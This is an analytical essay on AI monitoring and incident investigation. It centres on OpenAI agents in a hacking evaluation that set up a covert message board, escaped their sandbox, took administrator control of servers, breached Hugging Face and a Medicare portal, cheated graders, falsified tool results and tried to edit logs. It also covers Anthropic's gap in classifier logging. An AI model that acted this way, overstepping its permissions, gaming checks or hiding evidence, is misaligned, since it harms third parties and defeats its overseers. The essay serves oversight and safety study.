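Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect or predict a model's behaviour from the records it leaves, particularly its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which suggests that monitorability can fall from one model to the next. A fall would also distort trends in the number of problems found, because the real number is the number of flags multiplied by precision and divided by recall. Suppose a developer finds 80 real problems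 with one model, at 80 per cent recall, and 40 with its successor. If recall stayed the same, the total fell from 100 to 50. If recall dropped to 40 per cent, the total is still 100, and the apparent improvement came entirely from weaker monitoring.

### Anthropic's eleven-month logging gap

A developer can have a good detector and lose its output because of one setting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case, quoting Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not protect the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

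The cause was a software switch that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic, in the report's words, "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic had still captured and stored the raw transcripts, but nothing reached a reviewer. The number of alerts from these platforms would have been zero, the same as if no contractor had ever asked about biological weapons.

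Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations had potential harmful uses as well as legitimate ones.

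This is fairly good evidence about the 62. The red-teaming transcripts deserve more suspicion, because Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, including as a red teamer. If the 30 were a random sample of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, and none contained serious misuse, then at 95 per cent confidence up to about 35 of the 378 could still contain it. Reading flagged transcripts also doesn't establish how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

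In its previous risk report, from February, Anthropic had also overlooked this gap. It listed real-time classifiers and offline monitoring among its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons but did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has since revised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low" and now believes other similar problems are more likely to exist.

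The blog post on the August report recommends that logging continue when someone turns off blocking, and that operators regularly send each detector a test case it should flag. A working detector that catches 80 per cent of daily test cases has less than a 1 per cent chance of missing three in a row, so staff could have noticed the missing flags within days instead of eleven months.

The gap also affects one of Anthropic's arguments for low risk. As thezvi paraphrases it, a model would have to think a lot about serious sabotage to succeed even once, so monitors would catch it at least once. If a company acts on 40 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of missing ten in a row. But if all ten pass through a platform where someone has turned off the flags, the company misses every one. The argument therefore depends more on whether monitoring has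 large gaps than on its average recall.

An outside tip, rather than Anthropic's own monitoring, revealed a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model, and used it for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers that block harmful requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

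### Activity outside the logs

NIST's catalogue of monitoring problems is useful for finding gaps before an incident does. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service is consistent
- human factors, including the quality of outputs and how transparent the system is to people
- security against attack and misuse
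- compliance with laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts on people

A company could monitor its coding agent closely in the first two categories, charting repaired builds and server uptime, and record nothing about the passwords the agent uses.

Workshop participants also described activity that an operator may not see. Employees use AI services through personal accounts and devices, and third-party applications may handle a company's data in ways the company cannot observe. Identifiers for linking an action to a particular agent are still immature. A developer's monitoring of its own internal agents may also be incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal work by its frontier agents, which implies that it had not covered those forms before and still did not cover all internal work.

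When a customer runs the agent, the records may be split between the customer and the model's developer. The developer may have the prompts and responses that passed through its servers, but not the package server's login records. The customer has those records but may not have the model's full chain of thought. If the customer runs a downloaded model on its own hardware, the developer may have no records at all. The developer and customer cannot always combine their records. Rao and colleagues cite legal obstacles, including privacy commitments to business customers and personal data that a company cannot share without consent.

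Harm can also occur on systems that neither organisation owns. Fifteen systems installed the package that Mythos 5 uploaded, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security vendor's database. Anthropic's transcript records what the model did and the responses it received. Only the owners of those systems could check what else the package had done there.

Privacy limits what operators should collect. Timestamps and details of an agent's activity may identify its user, even without a name. Aggregated analysis reduces this risk and works well for common behaviour, as in Anthropic's study of Claude Code. But an engineer investigating a suspicious login needs the details of that session. A company might keep aggregate counts for years and full transcripts for a shorter time, with strict rules about who can read them.

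Deleting records protects users but also sets a deadline for discovering problems. Anthropic could find the January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. A company that deleted them after 90 days would have lost its main record of the incident by May.

### Records an agent can change

An agent with administrator rights on the build machine may be able to alter or delete the logs stored there. It can also leave a false record without touching the logs. In Bousetouane's tests, agents claimed to have made updates they had never made. A company that treats the agent's summary as telemetry would count those updates as done.

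Missing records can hamper an investigation. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an agent that deleted a large number of tasks while running outside Anthropic's offline monitoring and with permission checks turned off. Because the execution logs were missing, staff could not determine exactly what the agent had been trying to do. The blog post recommends that, before the agent starts, the task's details be written to an append-only log, which lets software add entries but not remove them.

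Recording is safer when systems outside the agent's control do it. A network gateway can log every connection from the build machine, and the package server can log every login, whatever the agent writes about its own actions. The company should store those logs where the agent's credentials do not work and compare them with the harness's records. If the gateway logged 41 connections in a night and the harness logged 40, an engineer should identify the extra connection before the agent runs again.

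## Which warnings were seen before the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Logs and alerts prevent harm only if someone reads them, understands them and acts in time. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people at OpenAI had noticed related behaviour at least three times. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym in an internal evaluation, not in a customer product, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity switched off. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, also with reduced safeguards, contributed less.

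At each stage, the evidence could have been missing from OpenAI's records, recorded but not read, or read and misjudged. Better logging helps only if the evidence was missing, and more monitoring helps if nobody read it. If staff misjudged it, the company needs better rules about when to stop a run and who decides.

### Messages between agents

The first signs came from training runs, before the evaluation. On May 8, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that relied on files stored online, but the agent had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server. On May 12, an agent in another run couldn't reach a file it needed, so it wrote a note on the server asking others to upload it. Agents began finding such notes the next day, and over time they turned the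 server into a message board, although OpenAI meant them to work separately.

OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the server, so they could write these notes without breaking in. A detector that looked only for intrusions might have found nothing wrong. But there was evidence in the notes themselves, which were on OpenAI's own server, and in the agents' chains of thought, where they had reasoned about the notes.

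Nobody seems to have examined it for about two weeks. OpenAI monitored chains of thought, but mainly those of the agents its employees used for coding. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites Reuters' reporting that models under evaluation ran on a separate system, which OpenAI did not monitor by default.

In emails sent months before the incident, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. They say executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took any security concerns seriously. The employees had identified the gap that let the early messages go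 unread, though as far as the report indicates, they had not predicted this incident.

### Tasks that no model had solved

In May, missing files had accidentally made some training tasks impossible. ExploitGym had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible too. OpenAI investigated this after the incident and found 198 unsolved tasks, which made up most of the tasks discussed on the message board.

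OpenAI could probably have identified most of the 198 tasks from its ordinary evaluation results before July, so this evidence was also available but unexamined. Removing all of them might have been a mistake, because some may just be very hard, and hard tasks keep a benchmark from saturating. OpenAI could have kept the tasks and reviewed those runs more closely. The 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark, so reviewers could have covered nearly all the tasks that agents discussed with roughly a fifth of the effort needed to review every run.

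The link between unsolved tasks and the message board may be partly due to longer runs, since the models rarely gave up. Either way, a long run on a task with no known solution deserved extra attention.

Training had also rewarded agents for working around obstacles. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent took control of its own machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents had not become much more common, but a larger share of them were serious, such as those that shared data.

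The chains of thought could have revealed these trends, since OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" there about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. The rewards could not have, because a run that succeeded by cheating looked like any other success. OpenAI had recorded the chains of thought all along but found the trends only in hindsight.

### The late-May observation and the June 27 alert

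By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the package server. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone take this to mean that OpenAI knew about the problem by late May.

One team knew about the message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it, or understand its significance, in early July. OpenAI does not say whom the team told or what the team did next. Someone may have misjudged the observation, or it may never have reached a person who could act on it.

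The intrusion was more than six weeks away, and OpenAI had not yet trained the model that would lead it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" model to June 11. That model could use the same server and read messages that earlier models had left there. It appears to be the research model that later led the attack on Hugging Face.

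On June 26, agents took administrator control of the package server. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

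This is the clearest case of people examining evidence and misjudging it. The activity was in the logs, the detector flagged it, and the responders correctly identified much of what was happening, so better log coverage or detector recall would have made no difference.

Outsiders can't tell whether the decision was careless or followed OpenAI's rules at the time. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. One plausible explanation for the decision is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a hacking alert looked like the test working normally. The same alert would be much harder to dismiss if a coding agent scanned the network while repairing a build. In a hacking test, responders have to ask whether the targets are part of the test, and the package server was not.

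The staff did not need to be certain that something was wrong to justify a pause. If a pause causes a loss of *C* and a breach causes a loss of *L*, a pause is worthwhile when the chance that it prevents a breach exceeds *C*/*L*. If *L* is 500 times *C*, the threshold is 0.2 per cent.

OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. It expects teams that receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 responders had established that the activity was real, so they would have had to pause the run if the new system had rated their alert that severe.

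### The partial repair of July 5 and 6

The run continued, and a week later the agents' activity overloaded the package server, which went down late on July 4. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day they had removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the server's developer. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

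The responders had correctly diagnosed a break-in, but ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that OpenAI did not yet understand its full scale. The June 27 responders had already identified the message board, so the company's leaders could have learned about it from a colleague's notes. A proper handover between the two inquiries might have helped more than another detector.

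OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online early on July 6, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. About 47 hours after the server came back, an agent reached the public internet again. Later on July 8, agents set up a new message board by a different method. The three failures were weak evidence that the repair had worked, because agents could still try another route.

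OpenAI had closed a route without changing the models' tendency to look for one. The research model had trained while the message board and internet access were available, and it still behaved as if they might be. Stopping the run on June 27 therefore might not have prevented the intrusion. It would have interrupted the agents a day after they gained administrator control, instead of leaving them with it for another week. But if OpenAI had repaired only the server, other runs could have caused the same problem later. OpenAI also needed to read the agents' reasoning and find out why they were communicating.

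### Hugging Face noticed first

The intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13. An agent obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server early on July 11 (UTC), and about eleven and a half hours later an agent ran its own commands there. Agents eventually ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

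OpenAI's report mentions no internal alert during those three days. OpenAI later reconstructed many of the agents' actions to the minute, presumably in large part from its own records, so most of the evidence was available at the time but had not been examined. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it already knew about the incident when it developed that monitoring.

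Hugging Face found the intrusion through its own telemetry. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which language models separate real security signals from everyday noise. The company recognised the attack when several of these signals fitted together. It then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and completed in hours a reconstruction that would usually have taken days. Its first attempts at this analysis used commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

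Hugging Face may not have detected the attack quickly. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend, and on Thursday, July 16, the company wrote that it had detected them "earlier this week". It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend responses had been slower. OpenAI may have had a similar problem, since its alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, at least in UTC. OpenAI does not say whether staffing affected its decisions.

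When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it knew that an autonomous system of agents was responsible, but neither it nor OpenAI knew which model the agents used. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. The Decoder relays an account in which the companies did not communicate until around July 20. OpenAI's account is more specific, and both may be right if the earlier reports counted only discussions about who was responsible.

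### How OpenAI found out

An alert about a different attack led OpenAI to discover its own role in the Hugging Face breach. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package server. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, though OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the breach. Without this attack, the company might have taken longer to discover what had happened.

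Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Agents read 956 stored secrets in that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI's timeline doesn't list any use of those credentials to interfere with monitoring, but a monitor is less dependable if the agents it monitors can obtain its credentials before anyone responds to its alert.

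On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack. During its investigation, Hugging Face had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The companies recognized the link when they compared their findings. They might have found it on July 17 if OpenAI had thought to ask whether its own agents were involved.

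In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility and wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity "internally". This was true of the activity on July 19, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had also detected the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

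### The Medicare portal

Organizations don't always notice when an agent breaches their systems. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after trying and failing to obtain non-public data from another Australian institution. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the case from government emails and messages, describes the agent as an internal one without the safeguards typical of public models. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

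OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The evidence was already in OpenAI's records, but apparently nobody there had understood it before the review. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, seems to have learned of the access only when OpenAI told it.

The table compares how long it took for someone at OpenAI to recognise each problem.

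| Problem | Began | Recognised at OpenAI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leaving messages for one another | May 12 | Around May 26 | About 14 days |
| Internet access through the package server | May 26 | Around May 26 | Little or none |
| Access to the Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | Up to 55 days |
| Administrator control of the package server | June 26 | July 5 | 9 days |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |

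OpenAI recognised the internet access fastest, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face 46 days later. Detection times are therefore a poor measure of monitoring unless the developer also reports how long it took to contain each problem and tell the people affected.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took another 29 days or more to tell the agency. On September 10 it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 35 hours later, and Services Australia did not begin checking whether the vulnerability was real until September 14. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's handling of the notification "unacceptable" and said the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The flaw had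 presumably remained open since June, so anyone else who found it could have used it.

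## What human investigation can establish after an incident

Investigators can spend days on an incident that lasted minutes, combine records from several organisations and ask staff why they acted as they did. They also know the outcome, which helps them decide which records matter but makes it hard to judge whether anyone could have recognised the problem at the time.

### The stages of an inquiry

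If a company learns that its coding agent logged in to the package server with an administrator password, it should first preserve the records, including the agent's transcript, the server's logs, a copy of the build machine, and the exact model, prompt and permissions. Containment can make the investigation harder. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI shut down the research model that had led the attack, moved it to restricted storage and removed the other copies. That was a sensible precaution, but it stopped researchers from rerunning the model to test their explanations.

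The company then decides which dates, systems and questions to cover. A narrow scope gives quicker answers but can exclude the cause. For example, an inquiry that covers only events from the login onward will miss that an engineer left the password on the machine three weeks earlier.

Investigators next put the records on a single timeline to reconstruct what happened. They can then test explanations. If engineers think the agent used the password because the approved route was down, they can rerun the task with the route working, enough times that if the agent never uses the password, the result is unlikely to be luck.

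Even a confirmed explanation may identify only the trigger, such as the outage. Investigators also look for causes that could produce a different incident later, such as training that rewarded finished builds however the agent achieved them, or the password that nobody removed. Finally, someone has to check the repair by recreating the original conditions and then varying them. OpenAI's repair of its package server in July blocked the route the agents had used, but the agents found another within about two days.

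### How METR and Redwood investigated

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face and is one of the most detailed published inquiries into AI agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free API credits to analyse the records with AI models.

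OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to hide their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the ExploitGym test itself contributed

OpenAI requested the last question. The original plan was for about two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and their understanding changed a good deal each time.

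| Visit | Main records | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 285 transcripts by the end; 1.2 million message-board entries, which arrived late on the last day | Too little about how complete the records were to draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts and entries | Most of the attack activity was missing from the transcripts |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | How the agents' large joint projects developed, and that some agents had falsified records |

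OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the attack activity.

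For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the transcripts of agents that had mentioned the main message board. The investigators repeated their check with another 100 messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and attributed six more to agents in the set. METR concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90 per cent of it. With a sample of 100, the 93 per cent figure has a margin of error of several percentage points either way, but it is clearly higher than the earlier 30 per cent.

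The check covers only the main message board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through files on outside services, and the investigators had to rely on transcript searches to judge that this was a small share of the communication. Even so, without the check they might have published an account based on less than a third of the attack.

Reconstructing the order of events took more work than it should have because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, though a few estimates were off by hours. The estimates are accurate enough to follow the attack, but not always to establish which of two agents did something first.

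### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents coordinated hundreds of others, and some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the rest.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the answers that ExploitGym expected. They had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they thought submitting these answers would fail. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, grew out of attempts to fool it.

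The investigators' analysis suggests that most of the agents they analysed mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, whereas the usual explanation, which OpenAI gives, is that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The investigators analysed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. They classified the scorer as the primary motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. METR warns that nobody had time to check these classifications carefully and that the two motives were often hard to separate.

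What the agents were trying to do affects the fix. If they were mainly trying to get solutions, OpenAI could remove much of the incentive by keeping solutions out of reach. If they were mainly trying to fool the scorer, that would help less, and OpenAI should put more effort into removing impossible tasks and deciding what agents should do when they can't finish.

The two reports also give different figures for impossible tasks. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had left only 22 per cent of the tasks unsolved. The difference may be because OpenAI's scorer did not check which weakness an agent had used, so agents could pass some "impossible" tasks by exploiting a different one. If so, a list of tasks that no model has solved would leave out some of the tasks most likely to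 encourage cheating.

Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Such doubts rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. The coding agent's owner therefore has a reason not to count on other agents to report misconduct unless tests show that they will.

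The investigators could not establish why some agents joined and others did not. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts came only from those that had encountered the message board. To find out what made joining more likely, investigators would also need transcripts from agents that had the same opportunity and stayed out. OpenAI's finding that agents joined more often in longer runs is a clue, but agents in those runs also had more time to come across the board.

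### When agents falsify the evidence

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain tool results that agents falsified while trying to find a way to make cheating look legitimate to the scorer. The cases that METR found were small, obvious tests whose preparations remained visible in the transcripts. The investigators looked for more ambitious falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out, because an agent that did it well would leave little evidence.

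OpenAI appears to contradict this finding. It reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive, but METR's transcripts, which came from OpenAI, contained falsified results. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI's monitors use a different record or if OpenAI means something narrower by "affected". The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so the question remains open. It matters because a monitor that receives falsified results could misjudge an agent no matter how good its detector is.

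The message board had a similar weakness, because agents had gained administrator access to the system it ran on by July 19 and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. METR found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages earlier in the month. It found no successful attempts and considers it unlikely that changes affected the results. If a company copies its logs every few minutes to a system the agent can't reach, investigators can compare the copies to work out roughly when someone changed the record.

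### Investigating agents with other agents

The investigators had six days, and most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). OpenAI redacted more exact figures. If the average were two million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words, which would take one person roughly 65 years to read full time.

The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. These analysis agents searched the transcripts for particular behaviours, read the most important passages and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but the passages were hard to understand without a lot of context. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from some of the searches.

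METR describes several mistakes by its analysis agents. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a Hugging Face code repository and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the original analysis might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

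METR found no evidence that Sol had lied in its analysis, but is not confident it would have noticed. The analysis could be unreliable even without deliberate deception, since a model that judges an action reasonable when performing it may judge it the same way when reviewing a transcript. Running part of the analysis with another developer's model would be a useful check, although models from different developers can share blind spots.

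These weaknesses affect some conclusions much more than others. A person can check an analysis agent's report that an agent did something by reading the relevant passage, but checking a report that no agent did it would require reading every transcript. The search for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten results, but only three to six were genuine. The search for falsified records missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. Even if the alerting search missed half of all cases, there would be only about six to twelve among 1,300 transcripts, so the finding that such thoughts were rare is fairly safe. The finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people is less safe, because the behaviour is subtle and Sol may have interpreted it charitably.

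The investigators could have measured this weakness by having people read a random selection of passages without seeing Sol's conclusions. If those people found 20 instances of deception and Sol had flagged 12 of them, Sol's estimated recall would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 36 to 81 per cent. That range is wide, but it would give some idea of how many cases Sol had missed.

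Using AI was still defensible, since METR says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without it in the time available. The investigators also think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, which is an argument for giving future inquiries more people and longer deadlines.

### The terms and their critics

OpenAI set the inquiry's dates as June 26 to July 13. This left out the training runs in May, when agents started leaving messages for one another, and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19. Almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators could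 not use the research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, which paraphrases others. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report discloses it. OpenAI commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

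Mother Jones questioned in a headline whether the assessment was independent. Other critics argued that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that OpenAI gained the credibility of an outside inquiry without giving up control. The investigators' future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill, which gives them a reason to be gentle even if nobody asks them to. Some critics want the law to require independent inquiries after serious incidents, as many countries do for air accidents.

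The investigators acknowledge part of this. They write that they knew a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims and point out that OpenAI answered their questions, supplied more data on request and invited them back to fill gaps they had identified.

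Readers can reasonably trust the report's facts more than its emphasis. A company would not choose to publicise its findings about 700 attackers and falsified records, and the investigators explain their methods in enough detail for others to criticise them. But outsiders can't reread the transcripts, and it is hard to know what a team with no interest in future access would have stressed. The report's narrow scope is a larger problem than the redactions, because even an accurate account of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13 can't establish why OpenAI trained a model that would do it.

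### What OpenAI found in its training records

Besides the increase in probing, OpenAI's retrospective review found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. OpenAI also believes that the agents' unauthorised messages grew out of legitimate training in working together through an official collaboration tool.

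These explanations are plausible, and OpenAI can point to rewards that would have encouraged the cheating. But a trend during training is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. For example, OpenAI could train otherwise similar models with and without the collaboration tool and compare how often agents improvise a message board. Such experiments are expensive on a large model, but a smaller one might provide some evidence.

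The trend may also come partly from how OpenAI measured it. The company had improved its searches to find the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. If early versions of the model misbehaved in less familiar ways, those searches would miss more of their misbehaviour, and the measured rate would rise even if the true rate had stayed the same. OpenAI could check for this by having people read random samples from early and late in training without knowing which were which.

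OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, a persistent model and messages from other agents. That may be true of the attack on Hugging Face in particular, but the underlying behaviour is not confined to one model. On July 19, agents from a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server. The METR investigators could have helped judge how unusual the incident was, but the agreed scope excluded that question.

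### Replaying an incident that everyone now understands

A counterfactual replay tests what a safeguard would have done if it had been in place during a past incident. For example, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. In theory, the company's new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity would then have left plenty of time to stop the attack.

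This is good evidence that the reasoning contained warning signs a monitor can detect. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor will catch the next incident, because OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident to improve its detection of this type of behaviour.

Even if OpenAI had developed the monitor without looking at the incident, one success would establish little about recall. A monitor that caught only 5 per cent of such incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching this one. To support a claim of at least 90 per cent recall with 95 per cent confidence, OpenAI's monitor would have to catch 29 separate incidents without a miss. OpenAI doesn't have 29 attacks on this scale to test it on, but it has many smaller cases in which agents probed their surroundings or contacted one another.

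An alert on July 9 would have helped only if responders took it seriously, and they would have been less likely to do so after dozens of false alarms that day. A useful replay would therefore run the monitor over all the activity from those weeks, including ordinary work, and count everything it flagged. Responders may also decide not to stop a run even when they correctly identify what the agents are doing, as happened after the June 27 alert.

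OpenAI could make the test fairer by freezing the monitor's settings and then running it on incidents that weren't used to develop it. The records of the Australian Medicare breach might be suitable if OpenAI hasn't already used them to tune the monitor. OpenAI could mix those records with harmless runs and give the resulting alerts to staff who don't know which runs contain an incident. Their decisions would show how well and how quickly people and the monitor work together.

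Choosing better incidents would still not show how agents would have reacted to the monitor, and OpenAI's auto-review replays have the same limit. If responders had paused some runs on July 9, agents in other runs might have tried something else.

### What a catalogue of incidents reveals

Investigators can learn things from many incidents that they could not learn from one. In its May 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived the people they worked for, or both. The incidents included escapes from test environments, fabricated results and, in one case, a fake screenshot.

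METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) places the incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. Deceptiveness covers steps to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to users or erasing records. Separating them is useful because they call for different safeguards. Tighter permissions might stop an agent that openly exceeds its task, but reviewers would have to catch one that stays within its permissions and invents its results. Scoring still requires judgement, since "knowingly" depends on what the agent understood at the time.

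A collection of cases like this can establish that a type of failure happens in real systems and at more than one company. It can also suggest which failures tend to occur together and help evaluators choose what to test. The coding agent's owner could check whether its own logs would have captured each of the 44 incidents.

The catalogue can't establish how often agents misbehave. To calculate a rate, METR would need to know how many runs the agents did and what share of the incidents the companies had noticed and reported. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents in the same amount of work. One detects and reports 30, and the other five. The company with better monitoring would appear to have six times as many incidents. A rise from 44 incidents to 88 could mean that agents had become worse, that companies were using them more, or that more people were looking for incidents.

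Even counting incidents is difficult. The attack on Hugging Face might be one incident or 700, depending on whether investigators count events or agents.

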